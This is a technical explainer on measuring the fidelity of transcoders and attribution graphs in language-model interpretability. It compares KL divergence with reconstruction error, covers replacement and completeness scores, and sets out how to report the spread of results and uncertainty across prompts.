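The term in square brackets is the variance of the logit error, with each token weighted by its probability under the original network. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore doesn't change this term, and a small error in the logit of a very unlikely token barely affects it.

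Errors also matter less when the original model is confident. With only two possible tokens, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,d^2$, where $p$ is the probability the original model gives one of them and $d$ is the error in the difference between their logits. For $d = 1$, this is about 0.125 nats if the original model gives each token 50%, but only about 0.005 nats if it gives one of them 99%.

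To connect this with reconstruction, let $e$ be the transcoder's error in the MLP output. Later layers turn it into a logit error of roughly $Ge$, where $G$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the MLP output. So

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top G^\top\left(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)G\,e, \qquad \text{squared error} = e^\top e$$

An error affects KL divergence only to the extent that it changes the differences between logits. If attention carries an error forward to later positions, the error has a different $G$ at each of those positions.

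The approximation becomes inaccurate for large errors. In the two-token case with equal probabilities, it gives 0.125 nats for $d = 1$, close to the exact 0.120. For $d = 4$, it gives 2.0 nats, but the exact value is 1.33. The approximation is useful for explaining why two measures disagree, but the KL divergence should come from running both models.

### An example with two directions

Suppose an MLP layer outputs two numbers, $a$ and $b$. On each token, $a$ is $+3$ or $-3$ and $b$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally common. There are two possible next tokens, and the difference between their logits is $0.05a + b$. The total variance of the output is $9 + 1 = 10$, and 90% of it comes from $a$, which barely affects the prediction.

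| Transcoder | FVU | Mean KL divergence | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces $a$, outputs 0 for $b$ | 10% | 0.11 nats | 50% |
| Reproduces $b$, outputs 0 for $a$ | 90% | 0.002 nats | 100% |

The transcoder that ignores $a$ makes errors three times as long as the one that ignores $b$, but its errors shift the logit difference by only 0.15, compared with 1 for the other. If a transcoder had room for only one of the two numbers, training on squared error would make it keep $a$ and drop $b$, even though $b$ has a much larger effect on the prediction.

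A real MLP layer has thousands of output dimensions. The sensitive directions also change from token to token because $G$ and $p$ do, so giving each direction a fixed weight in the squared error would solve only part of the problem.

### Pruned neurons against transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders to pruned neurons in open Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and found a case where methods rank in opposite orders on reconstruction and output matching.

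The neurons in these gated MLPs can have positive or negative activations, and the researchers treat the two signs as separate features. At each token they keep the $k$ strongest and set the rest to zero. They then apply a learned linear correction to the pruned output $y$:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$$

The matrix $W_{\text{recon}}$ starts as the identity, so the correction initially does nothing. The researchers trained it for 10,000 steps on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, to reduce both the FVU of each layer and the KL divergence from the original model.

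The corrected layer is still sparse, because the pruned output is a sum of $k$ vectors, one per active neuron, and applying a linear map to it gives another sum of $k$ vectors. Apart from adding the constant $b$, the correction only changes the vector each neuron contributes. The corrected layer is in effect a narrow transcoder with the original neurons as its encoder. In Gemma 3 4B, each corrected layer has 20,480 features, counting both signs, while the Gemma Scope transcoders have about 262,000.

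Without the correction, the pruned neurons did badly on both KL divergence and FVU, as Ameisen and colleagues had found for thresholded neurons. With the correction, their KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but their FVU remained higher. This pattern held across the models tested.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried two more elaborate corrections. One adds a learned linear map from the layer's input, like the one in a skip transcoder. The other also gives each neuron an extra learned contribution that applies only when the neuron is active. These additions lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence.

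The paper is inconsistent about how much the FVU fell. According to the main text, the reduction closes some of the remaining gap to the transcoders. The appendix places the transcoders between the simple correction and the one with the skip map, which would put neurons with a skip map ahead on both measures. In both passages, neurons with the simple correction have worse reconstruction than the transcoders but match the output better.

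### Whether the neurons' advantage comes from their training

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The results for the more elaborate corrections are decent evidence that some of the variance in MLP outputs, like the number $a$ in the example, has little effect on predictions. All the corrections had the same training objective and the same text, so a difference in training can't explain why FVU fell and KL divergence didn't. These results don't show whether transcoders use much of their capacity to capture that variance.

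The comparison between neurons and transcoders is weaker evidence because their training differed. The researchers trained the corrections partly on KL divergence, the same measure on which the neurons did better, and used FineWeb for both training and evaluation. The transcoders had neither advantage because the researchers evaluated them as released. The neurons outperformed the transcoders only after this extra training.

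Results from Bushnaq and colleagues show that the training objective alone can determine the outcome of such a comparison. Their subcomponents, which they trained on the model's output, gave a smaller loss increase at a given sparsity than transcoders trained on squared error, under all three definitions of sparsity they used. This consistent lead disappeared when they trained the transcoders on KL divergence too. The neurons' lead might disappear in the same way.

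A fairer test would give each transcoder the same linear correction, trained on the same text with the same losses. For Gemma 3 4B this would add about 6.6 million parameters per layer, or 1% of the size of the transcoder's decoder. A second test, training the neurons' correction on FVU alone, would also be useful. If the neurons still had the lower KL divergence in both tests, the evidence that transcoders contain irrelevant structure would be much stronger.

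Shabalin and Piotrowski have some evidence that doesn't depend on the correction. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they measured the cosine similarity between the transcoder's matrix of derivatives and the MLP layer's. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron-like features alone scored about the same, and the remaining features scored only about 0.05. In late layers, pruned neurons without correction matched or exceeded the full transcoder.

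These derivatives suggest another explanation for the neurons' lower KL divergence. As the error recursion showed, derivatives determine how a replacement layer responds to drifting inputs. The pruned layer still uses the original weights to compute its active neurons, so it may respond more like the original layer. If so, the lower KL divergence would come partly from better error propagation, and not only from leaving out irrelevant variance. Measuring KL divergence with clean inputs would help separate the two effects. Good derivatives aren't sufficient, though, because the uncorrected neurons had them and still gave a high KL divergence.

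### Training transcoders on the model's output

If squared error is the wrong target, an obvious remedy is to train transcoders directly on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with their four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model, training PLTs and CLTs to minimise the KL divergence from the original. They used 500 million tokens of text and 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer. They trained some transcoders with clean inputs and others with errors propagating. They also trained a set of PLTs one layer at a time, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

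They then tested each set under all three protocols and measured the increase in cross-entropy. The figures for PLTs were:

| Training protocol | Test protocol | Loss increase, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Error-propagating | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| Error-propagating | Clean-input | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Clean-input | Clean-input | 0.18 at best |
| Clean-input | Error-propagating | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Single-layer | Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 |
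| Single-layer | All four layers replaced | 0.56 to 0.99 |

CLTs showed the same pattern. The gap between matched and mismatched tests is a factor of 3 to 20 in the paper's text, but 5 to 20 in a figure caption. In the worst results, at 2.9 nats, the correct token keeps only about 6% of its original probability on geometric average.

Drift alone could explain why the clean-input transcoders fail when errors propagate, since they never saw altered inputs in training. The reverse failure is more informative, because a transcoder that had learned the layer's function should do well on clean inputs, yet the transcoders trained with propagating errors raised the loss by at least 1.6 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learned a mixture of the layer's function and a correction for the errors of earlier transcoders.

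Clean inputs also differed from the inputs those transcoders were trained on, which may account for part of the loss. But a replacement that fails on the original network's activations is a poor basis for claims about what the original layer does.

The PLTs trained one layer at a time were the most robust. Replacing a single layer caused an average increase of 0.13 to 0.19 nats, which adds up to 0.52 to 0.76 nats over four layers. Replacing all four at once caused an increase of 0.56 to 0.99 nats. If the low ends of these last two ranges come from the same transcoders, and so do the high ends, the combined damage was close to the sum of the separate effects but moderately above it.

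The same table shows the benefit of training the layers jointly. With every layer replaced and errors propagating, the jointly trained PLTs reached 0.32 nats, while the best result from separately trained PLTs was 0.56.

The experiment used one small model, and Goodfire was testing the transcoders as competitors to its own method. The loss increase for Goodfire's method stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 nats under all three protocols, though the best transcoders beat it when their training and test protocols matched. Every transcoder was trained on KL divergence, so the experiment doesn't show whether that objective caused the brittleness. To find out, one would need to run the same three tests on transcoders trained on squared error.

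### What happens to the features

Training on the output also seems to make features harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection, in which a language model sees several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Transcoders trained on squared error scored about as well as Goodfire's subcomponents did after the researchers filtered out those of low importance. Transcoders trained on the output scored lower.

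Their features were less reproducible too. The researchers trained transcoders from five random seeds. For each feature in one run, they found the most similar feature in another run by cosine similarity, then averaged the results:

| Transcoder | Trained on squared error | Trained on output KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| PLT | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| CLT | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Corrections for other transcoders' errors can't explain the drop for PLTs, because the KL-trained PLTs in this comparison learned one layer at a time, with no other transcoders in the network. A more likely reason, based on the second-order formula, is that KL divergence is almost unaffected by what a feature writes in inert directions, while squared error penalises a mismatch in any direction. Two KL-trained runs can therefore end with quite different decoder vectors that have nearly the same effect on the output.

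Some of the drop in similarity may therefore be harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these similarities, since a network may have many equally good decompositions. The lower intruder-detection scores are a more practical concern, because transcoders are only worth training if people can interpret their features.

### How one transcoder can repair another's error

In the simplest case, two layers write to the same residual stream. Suppose the transcoder for layer 1 outputs $y^1 + e$ and the transcoder for layer 2 outputs $y^2 - e$. If the first error affects nothing between them, the two errors cancel and the residual stream after layer 2 is exactly right. The model's output is then also right, so the KL divergence is zero even though both transcoders are wrong by $e$.

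Partial replacement would expose both errors. Without that test, a researcher examining layer 2 would find features that remove $e$ and might mistake them for part of the original network's computation.

Training with squared error on each MLP output discourages transcoders from making errors that cancel each other, because it penalizes each error separately. Training on the full replacement's KL divergence doesn't. Errors can still cancel when each transcoder receives the original model's activations as input. The layer 2 transcoder's input then doesn't contain the layer 1 transcoder's error, but the layer 2 transcoder may be able to predict that error, since the original's activations at layer 2 contain much of the information that determined it.

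Hu and colleagues addressed the problem in the training loss for their reasoning-model adapters. The loss includes the KL divergence of the full replacement, the normalised squared error of the residual stream at each layer, and a sparsity penalty. It also has two "bridging" terms, which join part of one model to part of the other. If $M^{\ell}$ is a block of the reasoning model, $\hat M^{\ell}$ the corresponding replacement block, and $h_\ell$ and $\hat h_\ell$ the two models' residual streams after that block, the bridging terms are

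$$\sum_{\ell}\text{KL}\left(p\,\|\,(M^{L}\circ\cdots\circ M^{\ell+1})(\hat h_{\ell})\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{\ell}\text{KL}\left(p\,\|\,(\hat M^{L}\circ\cdots\circ\hat M^{\ell+1})(h_{\ell})\right)$$

For simplicity, the notation treats the last block's output as a next-token distribution. The left-hand sum uses replacement blocks up to layer $\ell$ and original blocks afterwards, so it penalises an early transcoder that leaves an error for a later one to fix. The right-hand sum uses original blocks first and replacement blocks afterwards, so it penalises a later transcoder that makes an unnecessary correction.

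With 28 layers there are $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, ways to combine original and replaced layers. The bridging terms cover only the combinations with a single switch. Even computing all of these takes a lot of compute, so the researchers chose one switching point at random for each training step and computed both terms at that point.

Adapters trained without the bridging terms did worse under partial replacement, even though their residual stream error stayed low. A squared-error term on the residual stream was therefore not enough to make the layers interchangeable with the original network's. One reason may be that a large error in one layer's output is small compared with the whole stream. Such an error can still change the network's output considerably if it lies in a sensitive direction.

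Bridging losses would be worth testing on transcoders that replace whole MLP layers, where there are larger errors to hide.

### Finetuning on KL divergence after ordinary training

A researcher can also train transcoders on squared error first and add a KL term only for a short final stage. The features then start as approximations of their own layers, and a short finetune is less likely to turn them into something else. A few of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries were finetuned this way. In the neuron correction, a restricted version of the same idea, Shabalin and Piotrowski froze the neurons' encoders and trained only what came after them. They scaled the KL term to match the FVU term, following a recipe for short finetuning of sparse autoencoders.

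A short finetune still rewards transcoders for repairing other layers' errors, but researchers can detect this more easily by comparing the same transcoders before and after. If single-layer KL divergence falls while FVU rises slightly, the finetuning has probably moved errors into directions that affect the output less, as intended. If KL divergence falls for the full replacement but rises when researchers replace one layer at a time, the transcoders have probably learned to rely on one another.

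Finetuning each transcoder separately, with all other layers original, rules out such repairs, but the transcoders then don't learn to handle the altered inputs they will receive in a full replacement.

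## Scoring an attribution graph by replacement and completeness

Ameisen and colleagues call comparing outputs a "hard" evaluation of a full replacement model, because one bad error anywhere in the model can ruin the prediction. They add softer evaluations based on the attribution graph for a single prompt. That graph comes from the local replacement model, which always matches the original model's output because its error terms add back whatever the transcoders miss. The replacement and completeness scores measure how much those error terms contribute.

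### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has an embedding node for each token of the prompt and an output node for each candidate next token. The feature nodes between them each represent one active feature at one token position. An error node represents whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct in one layer at one position. For a ten-token prompt, the largest CLT on 18L, with 88 active features per token, would give about 880 feature nodes and 170 error nodes, one per position in each of the 17 MLP layers.

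Each edge measures how much one node adds to the input of a later one. For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$, the edge weight is

$$c_{ts} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^\top J^{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the vector it writes to layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J^{\ell \to \ell_t}$ describes how a vector written at the source's position reaches the target's position through residual connections and attention heads. This map is linear because attention patterns and normalisation denominators are frozen. It leaves out the MLP layers because feature and error nodes already account for their outputs. For a PLT, the sum has a single term.

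Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, and its decoder vector, when it reaches the target, has a dot product of 0.3 with the target's encoder vector. The edge weight is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the source is an error or embedding node, the calculation uses the error vector or the token's embedding instead of the activation times the decoder vector.

The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold, apart from any bias terms, so we can calculate what share of that input comes from errors. Embedding nodes have no incoming edges because the computation starts there. Error nodes have none because the graph does not include the causes of errors.

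### From edges to influence

An edge covers only a node's direct effect on another. A feature may also reach the output through a chain of later features, and an error may enter at any point in that chain. Ameisen and colleagues combine direct and indirect effects into one number, called influence:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights coming into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
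3. Multiply the resulting shares along each path, and add up the products for all paths between each pair of nodes.
4. Average the results over the output nodes, weighted by the probability of each output token.

Step 2 gives a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|c_{ts}|}{\sum_{s'} |c_{ts'}|}$$

The rows for embedding and error nodes contain only zeros. $A$ holds all the one-step paths, $A^2$ all the two-step paths, and so on, so step 3 is

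$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Edges never lead back to an earlier layer, so the series stops at the longest path in the graph. Let $p_k$ be the probability of output node $k$, rescaled so that these probabilities sum to 1. The influence of node $n$ is then

$$v_n = \sum_k p_k\, B_{kn}$$

A program can compute this without inverting a large matrix. It starts with the vector of output probabilities, repeatedly multiplies it by $A$ from the right, and adds up the results.

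The published pseudocode mistakenly multiplies $B$, rather than its transpose, by the vector of output weights. When the rows of $B$ are targets, this gives zero for every node, because output nodes don't feed into anything.

### The two formulas

The replacement score compares the influence of embeddings with that of errors:

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\sum_{n \in \text{embeddings}} v_n}{\sum_{n \in \text{embeddings}} v_n + \sum_{n \in \text{errors}} v_n}$$

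Every path, traced back as far as it goes, begins at an embedding or an error. Since each node's shares sum to 1, the denominator is 1, and the score equals the total influence of the embeddings.

Completeness looks at each node's direct inputs. Let $u_n$ be the share of node $n$'s inputs that comes straight from error nodes. Then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_n w_n\,(1 - u_n)}{\sum_n w_n}$$

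The sum runs over feature and output nodes. The weight $w_n$ is the influence $v_n$ for a feature and the probability $p_n$ for an output node.

### A small graph worked through

Take a graph with one embedding E, two features F1 and F2, two errors R1 and R2, and one output Y. The shares after step 2 are:

| Node | From E | From F1 | From F2 | From R1 | From R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1.0 | | | | |
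| F2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | | 0.2 | |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

F2 affects Y only directly, so its influence is 0.5. F1 affects Y directly and through F2, which gives $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$. For the three nodes without inputs,

$$v_E = 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.7$$

$$v_{R1} = 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.2, \qquad v_{R2} = 0.1$$

The terms in the line for E are E's direct edge, E's edge into F2 times F2's influence, and E's edge into F1 times F1's influence. The replacement score is $0.7/(0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.70$.

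For completeness, Y has weight 1 and gets 80% of its inputs from nodes other than errors. F2 has weight 0.5 and also gets 80%. F1 has weight 0.5 and gets 100%. So

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1.0}{1 + 0.5 + 0.5} = \frac{1.7}{2} = 0.85$$

A program that sums over every row of the matrix would count E, R1 and R2 as fully explained, because their rows are empty and so none of their inputs come from errors. Their combined influence is 1, which would raise completeness to $(1.7 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.90$. It makes little sense to count an error node as explained, but the mistake is easy to make and hard to notice in the result.

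Many researchers build their graphs with the open library circuit-tracer. Its package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a single file, `graph.py`, for both pruning and influence. Running the small graph above through any such program will show how it treats nodes without inputs. The score will be 0.85 if the program leaves them out and 0.90 if it includes them.

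### Why completeness gives partial credit

Ameisen and colleagues say that completeness gives more partial credit, whereas the replacement score rewards complete explanations. A chain of features makes the difference clear. Suppose every node in the chain gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error:

| Steps from the output back to the embedding | Replacement | Completeness |
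|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

Completeness stays at 0.90 because every node is 90% explained. The replacement score falls by another tenth at each step, since an error anywhere on the path reduces the influence of the embedding at the start of the path.

The two scores are in fact tied together. Imagine walking backwards from the output, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share, until the walk reaches an embedding or an error. The replacement score is the probability of ending at an embedding. Completeness is the share of all steps that don't land on an error. A walk can land on an error only once, at its last step, so with $L$ as the average number of steps,

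$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{replacement}}{L}$$

In the small graph, $L$ is 2 and the formula gives $1 - 0.30/2 = 0.85$, as before. Two graphs with the same completeness can therefore have very different replacement scores if their paths differ in length.

### Scores for 18L

Ameisen and colleagues list the scores below for dictionaries with 10 million features. The last column was added here, using the formula above and assuming that both scores in a row describe the same graph.

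| Dictionary | Replacement | Completeness | Implied average steps, $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 | about 2.0 |
| PLTs | 0.37 | 0.78 | about 2.9 |

Ameisen and colleagues don't say whether these scores belong to the two example graphs linked in the original table or are averages over their evaluation set, 260 short passages from a public text collection. The layout suggests that they belong to the linked graphs. Each row links to one graph, apparently for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone". The researchers pruned these graphs and don't say whether they calculated the scores before or after pruning.

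The paper separately plots averages over the evaluation set for unpruned graphs, and reports that moving from PLTs to CLTs brought the biggest improvement of any change in method. So the CLT's lead doesn't depend on one prompt, but 0.61 and 0.37 shouldn't be quoted as typical values for the two architectures.

Judging by the figures, the researchers also seem to have excluded nodes without inputs from the completeness score. If they had included them, the CLT's scores would imply an average of about 0.95 steps per path, which is impossible because every path has at least one. Rounding could raise the average to just over one step, but then almost nothing in the graph would pass through a feature.

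The CLT scores much higher than the PLTs on replacement but only slightly higher on completeness, mostly because its paths are shorter. With the CLT's path lengths and the PLTs' completeness of 0.78, the replacement score would be about 0.57. On these figures, shorter paths account for about 20 of the 24 points separating the two architectures on replacement, and lower error at each step accounts for about 4.

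Whether those 20 points count as fidelity depends on what the original network does. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the CLT replaced them all with features in layer 1. If the original network only amplifies the same information over seven layers, little is lost, and the CLT avoids six chances to pick up error. But the PLT graph also had something like a loop, in which Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two groups then reinforced each other over later layers. The CLT graph didn't show this. If the original network works this way, the CLT's mechanism diverges from it as Ameisen and colleagues warn, yet the CLT's replacement score could still be higher than the PLT's.

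### How pruning changes the scores

A full graph is too large to read because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by influence and keep the top nodes that together account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. They score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of its target's input by the target's influence, and keep the top edges that together account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

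The scores can also show how much a pruned graph still explains, if removed nodes count as errors. For a prompt in which 18L completes the acronym of the invented "International Advanced Security Group", the results were:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts are cheap. Going from 236 nodes to 137 costs 4 points of completeness, while going from 55 to 27 costs 12.

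In the small graph, removing F1 turns its edges into error edges. E then reaches Y only directly and through F2, so the replacement score drops from 0.70 to $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.20$. Completeness drops from 0.85 to 0.47. Removing F2 instead would leave a higher replacement score of 0.30, although F1 and F2 have the same influence, because the part of F2's input that came from R1 already counted as error.

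Deleting F1 and rescaling the remaining inputs to sum to 1 would treat F1 as if it had never contributed, giving a replacement score of 0.44 instead of 0.20. Deleting the error nodes in the same way would give a score of 1.0 for any graph in which every feature and output still had some input.

Pruning can only lower the two scores, because it turns explained input into error and shortens paths. The acronym graph must therefore have had a completeness of at least 0.87 before pruning. Comparing its default score of 0.70 with another prompt's unpruned 0.80 would wrongly suggest that the transcoder handled the acronym worse. A pruned score depends on the researcher's threshold as well as the transcoder and the prompt, so it is only comparable with scores from graphs pruned in the same way.

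Neither score applies to the simplified diagrams that researchers draw from a pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score theirs because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem.

### Contributions that cancel

Taking absolute values discards whether an input pushes a node up or down. Suppose an output gets +10 from one feature, −10 from another and +1 from an error. The features supply $20/21$, or about 95%, of the absolute input, but they cancel, so the net effect comes entirely from the error. Conversely, two large errors that cancel count fully against the transcoder even though they have no net effect on the node.

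Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. In this example it would give the features $10/11$, or 91%, which is hardly better. The choice changes the score, so a report should state which method was used.

The scores are also biased in favour of features. All the error in one layer at one position forms a single node, so any opposing contributions within it cancel before the program takes absolute values. Features in the same layer have separate nodes, so their opposing contributions add up instead of cancelling.

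For example, suppose 100 features each add +1 or −1 to a later node, with random signs. Their absolute contributions total 100, but their net effect will typically be around 10. An error node that also contributes 10 would make up only $10/110$, or 9%, of the total absolute input, despite having as much net effect as all the features together. A transcoder could therefore raise its score without reducing its error by splitting its output into many features that partly cancel.

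It is fairly easy to test how much this matters in real graphs. Before taking absolute values, a researcher could sum the edges from all features in the same layer and position, as the graph already does for errors. If the error shares rise sharply, cancellation has been inflating the score.

### Computation that the graph leaves out

Both scores cover only what the graph contains, so omissions can't lower them. The largest omission is why attention heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" straight to the output. These edges are correct, but they don't explain how the model picked out that word. Attention heads probably found it by attending to the word after the earlier "Aunt", but the graph takes their attention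 patterns as given.

The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. An edge through an attention head counts as explained if it starts at a feature or an embedding, so a graph could score well on both measures and contain nothing about the step that a researcher wants to understand. The researchers found that this made their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

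Attribution graphs can also miss suppression. A suppressed feature has an activation of zero, so by default neither it nor whatever suppressed it appears in the graph. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and facts suppress a set of "can't answer" features, so explaining why the model answers a question requires knowing why those features were inactive. Researchers can add inactive features to a graph by hand, but they must already suspect which ones matter.

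### A high score without the right output

The graph records contributions with every feature at the activation it had when the error terms were present, so a replacement score of 0.70 does not mean that the transcoders would get 70% of the way to the output without those terms.

The small graph and its scores can be the same even when removing R1 has different effects. Suppose all its edges are positive and the shares are also the actual input sizes, so that F2's total input is 1.0. If F2 is a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 0.9, removing R1 lowers F2's input to 0.8 and switches it off. Y then gets 0.2 from F1 and 0.1 from E, which is 30% of its original input instead of 70%. If the threshold is 0.5, F2 stays on at 0.8 and Y gets $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3$, or exactly 70%.

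Only a run without error terms can show what the transcoders produce by themselves. Top-1 agreement of the full replacement model tests this. Ameisen and colleagues use the graph scores to track improvements in their dictionaries and to find prompts that their method handles badly, but they don't regard the scores as quantities to optimise for their own sake.

### Replacement score against L0

Shabalin and Piotrowski used the replacement score to compare open transcoders with pruned neurons. They drew graphs for 30 short passages, chosen so that the next token was rare, had not appeared earlier in the passage, and was predicted correctly by the original model. They then plotted the score against the number of active features per token in each layer.

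With about 10 to 100 active features, the range researchers normally use, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. One Gemma Scope version was trained to use roughly 50 features per token and the other roughly 150. The denser version scored highest when the graphs kept many features and tied for highest with the sparser version when they kept few.

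Keeping more units raises the score, up to 1.0 for an unpruned MLP, so the score alone is not enough to rank methods. The curves show that reaching a given score takes fewer active units with a Gemma Scope transcoder than with the MLP's neurons.

This ranking reverses the earlier one on output distributions, where pruned neurons with a learned correction had a lower KL divergence than transcoders. The two results are compatible because the correction probably wasn't used in the graphs, which Shabalin and Piotrowski describe as built from sparsified MLPs. Researchers have some reason to prefer the Gemma Scope transcoders for readable graphs of single prompts and the corrected neurons for a stand-in for the whole model.

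The comparison is also uneven in ways that matching L0 doesn't correct. Edges between transcoder features are exact once attention and normalisation are frozen. A neuron's activation in a gated MLP isn't a simple sum of contributions from its inputs, so the researchers needed a further rule, RelP, to divide the credit between them. That rule could account for some of the difference between the curves. The cancellation bias may also affect the two methods differently, since it depends on how often their units have opposing effects.

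In a larger set of graphs, with up to 200 prompts for each of nine open transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found median replacement scores from 0.40 to 0.66. The two highest-scoring transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, appear to be cross-layer. Shorter paths would raise their scores even if they had no less error at each step, but model size could also explain the result, since both models are among the smaller ones in the set. Publishing completeness next to each median would help separate the two explanations, because the two scores together give a rough estimate of the average path length.

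## How fidelity varies between prompts and outside the training data

A median replacement score over 200 prompts describes a typical prompt, but researchers usually draw graphs for prompts on which the model does something surprising, such as refusing a disguised request or solving a problem in several steps. The transcoders may be much less accurate on these prompts than on the ones used to compute the median.

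Average agreement is calculated over many tokens that are easy to predict. Hu and colleagues attribute the 61% agreement between their base and reasoning models to the many tokens with low entropy, where the model is almost certain what comes next. A replacement model can therefore have high average agreement with the original and still fail on many of the uncertain tokens.

### How a low average can hide replaced predictions

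Suppose researchers run two replacement models, A and B, on the same 1,000 positions. With A, the KL divergence is 0.005 nats at 992 of them. At the other eight, the original gives its favourite token a probability of 0.90 and an alternative 0.10, while A gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence at each of these eight positions is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.05} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.95} \approx 2.38 \text{ nats}$$

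With B, the divergence is 0.024 nats everywhere and the favourite token never changes.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL divergence | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Median | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| 99th percentile | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| 99.5th percentile | 2.38 | 0.024 |
| Top-1 agreement | 99.2% | 100% |

The means are equal, A's median is better, and A's failures are too rare to show up even at the 99th percentile. If the eight positions are the ones containing the answer to a factual question, A fails on every token that a study of factual recall would examine.

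Because KL divergence is never negative, a low mean limits how many positions can have a large divergence. If the mean is $m$, at most a share $m/k$ of positions can have a divergence of $k$ nats or more. Changing a top prediction that the original network gives 90% probability takes at least 0.37 nats, because its probability has to fall to 50% or less. With a mean of 0.024 nats, this could happen at up to 6.5% of positions, or 130,000 positions in a test on two million tokens.

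### Reporting the spread

The most useful plot is a histogram of the KL divergence at each position, on a logarithmic scale because the values can range from below 0.0001 to several nats. A report without room for a histogram can give the median and the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles. It can also give the number of positions where the original model assigned its top token at least 90% probability and the replacement ranked another token first. Top-1 agreement does not distinguish these serious failures from harmless swaps between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

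Estimating high percentiles requires a lot of data. In a sample of 10,000 positions, only ten lie above the 99.9th percentile, and all ten could come from one strange document.

Breaking the results down can show where the failures are:

- **Position in the text.** In a full replacement, attention carries errors forward, so later positions may be worse. KL divergence suits this breakdown better than the loss increase, which was too noisy for it in the Gemma Scope tests.
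- **Token frequency.** A transcoder has had fewer chances to learn features for rare tokens. The report should say whether it groups positions by the token that the model is reading or the one it is predicting, because the same position can be rare in one sense and common in the other.
- **Domain.** News, code, mathematics and chat each need their own figures, along with the number of prompts behind them.

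Differences in the original's confidence complicate all three comparisons. By the second-order formula, the same error in the logits gives a KL divergence about 25 times as large when the original is split evenly between two tokens as when it is 99% sure of one. Code contains many predictable brackets and repeated names, so its average KL divergence could be low even if the transcoders handle it badly. Comparing domains only at positions where the original has similar confidence removes most of this effect. Reporting FVU for each domain also helps, because FVU doesn't depend on the output distribution.

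### Intervals over prompts

Tokens from the same text are not independent. They share a topic and a style, and in a full replacement they also share errors through attention. With $n$ tokens per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between the divergences at any two of them, the standard error of the mean is larger than a calculation over independent tokens would suggest, by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

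For 50 prompts of 200 tokens each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 4.6. The 10,000 tokens then carry about as much information as 480 independent ones.

The bootstrap gives a better interval with little effort. Given 50 prompts, a program draws 50 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the mean or percentile from all their tokens. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If many prompts come from one template or document, the program should draw whole templates or documents instead. To compare two dictionaries, it should calculate the difference in their scores on each draw, because the same prompts tend to be hard for both.

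A small sample of prompts can miss failures. A replacement model that gives the right token on all 50 tested prompts of some type could still fail on nearly 6% of such prompts.

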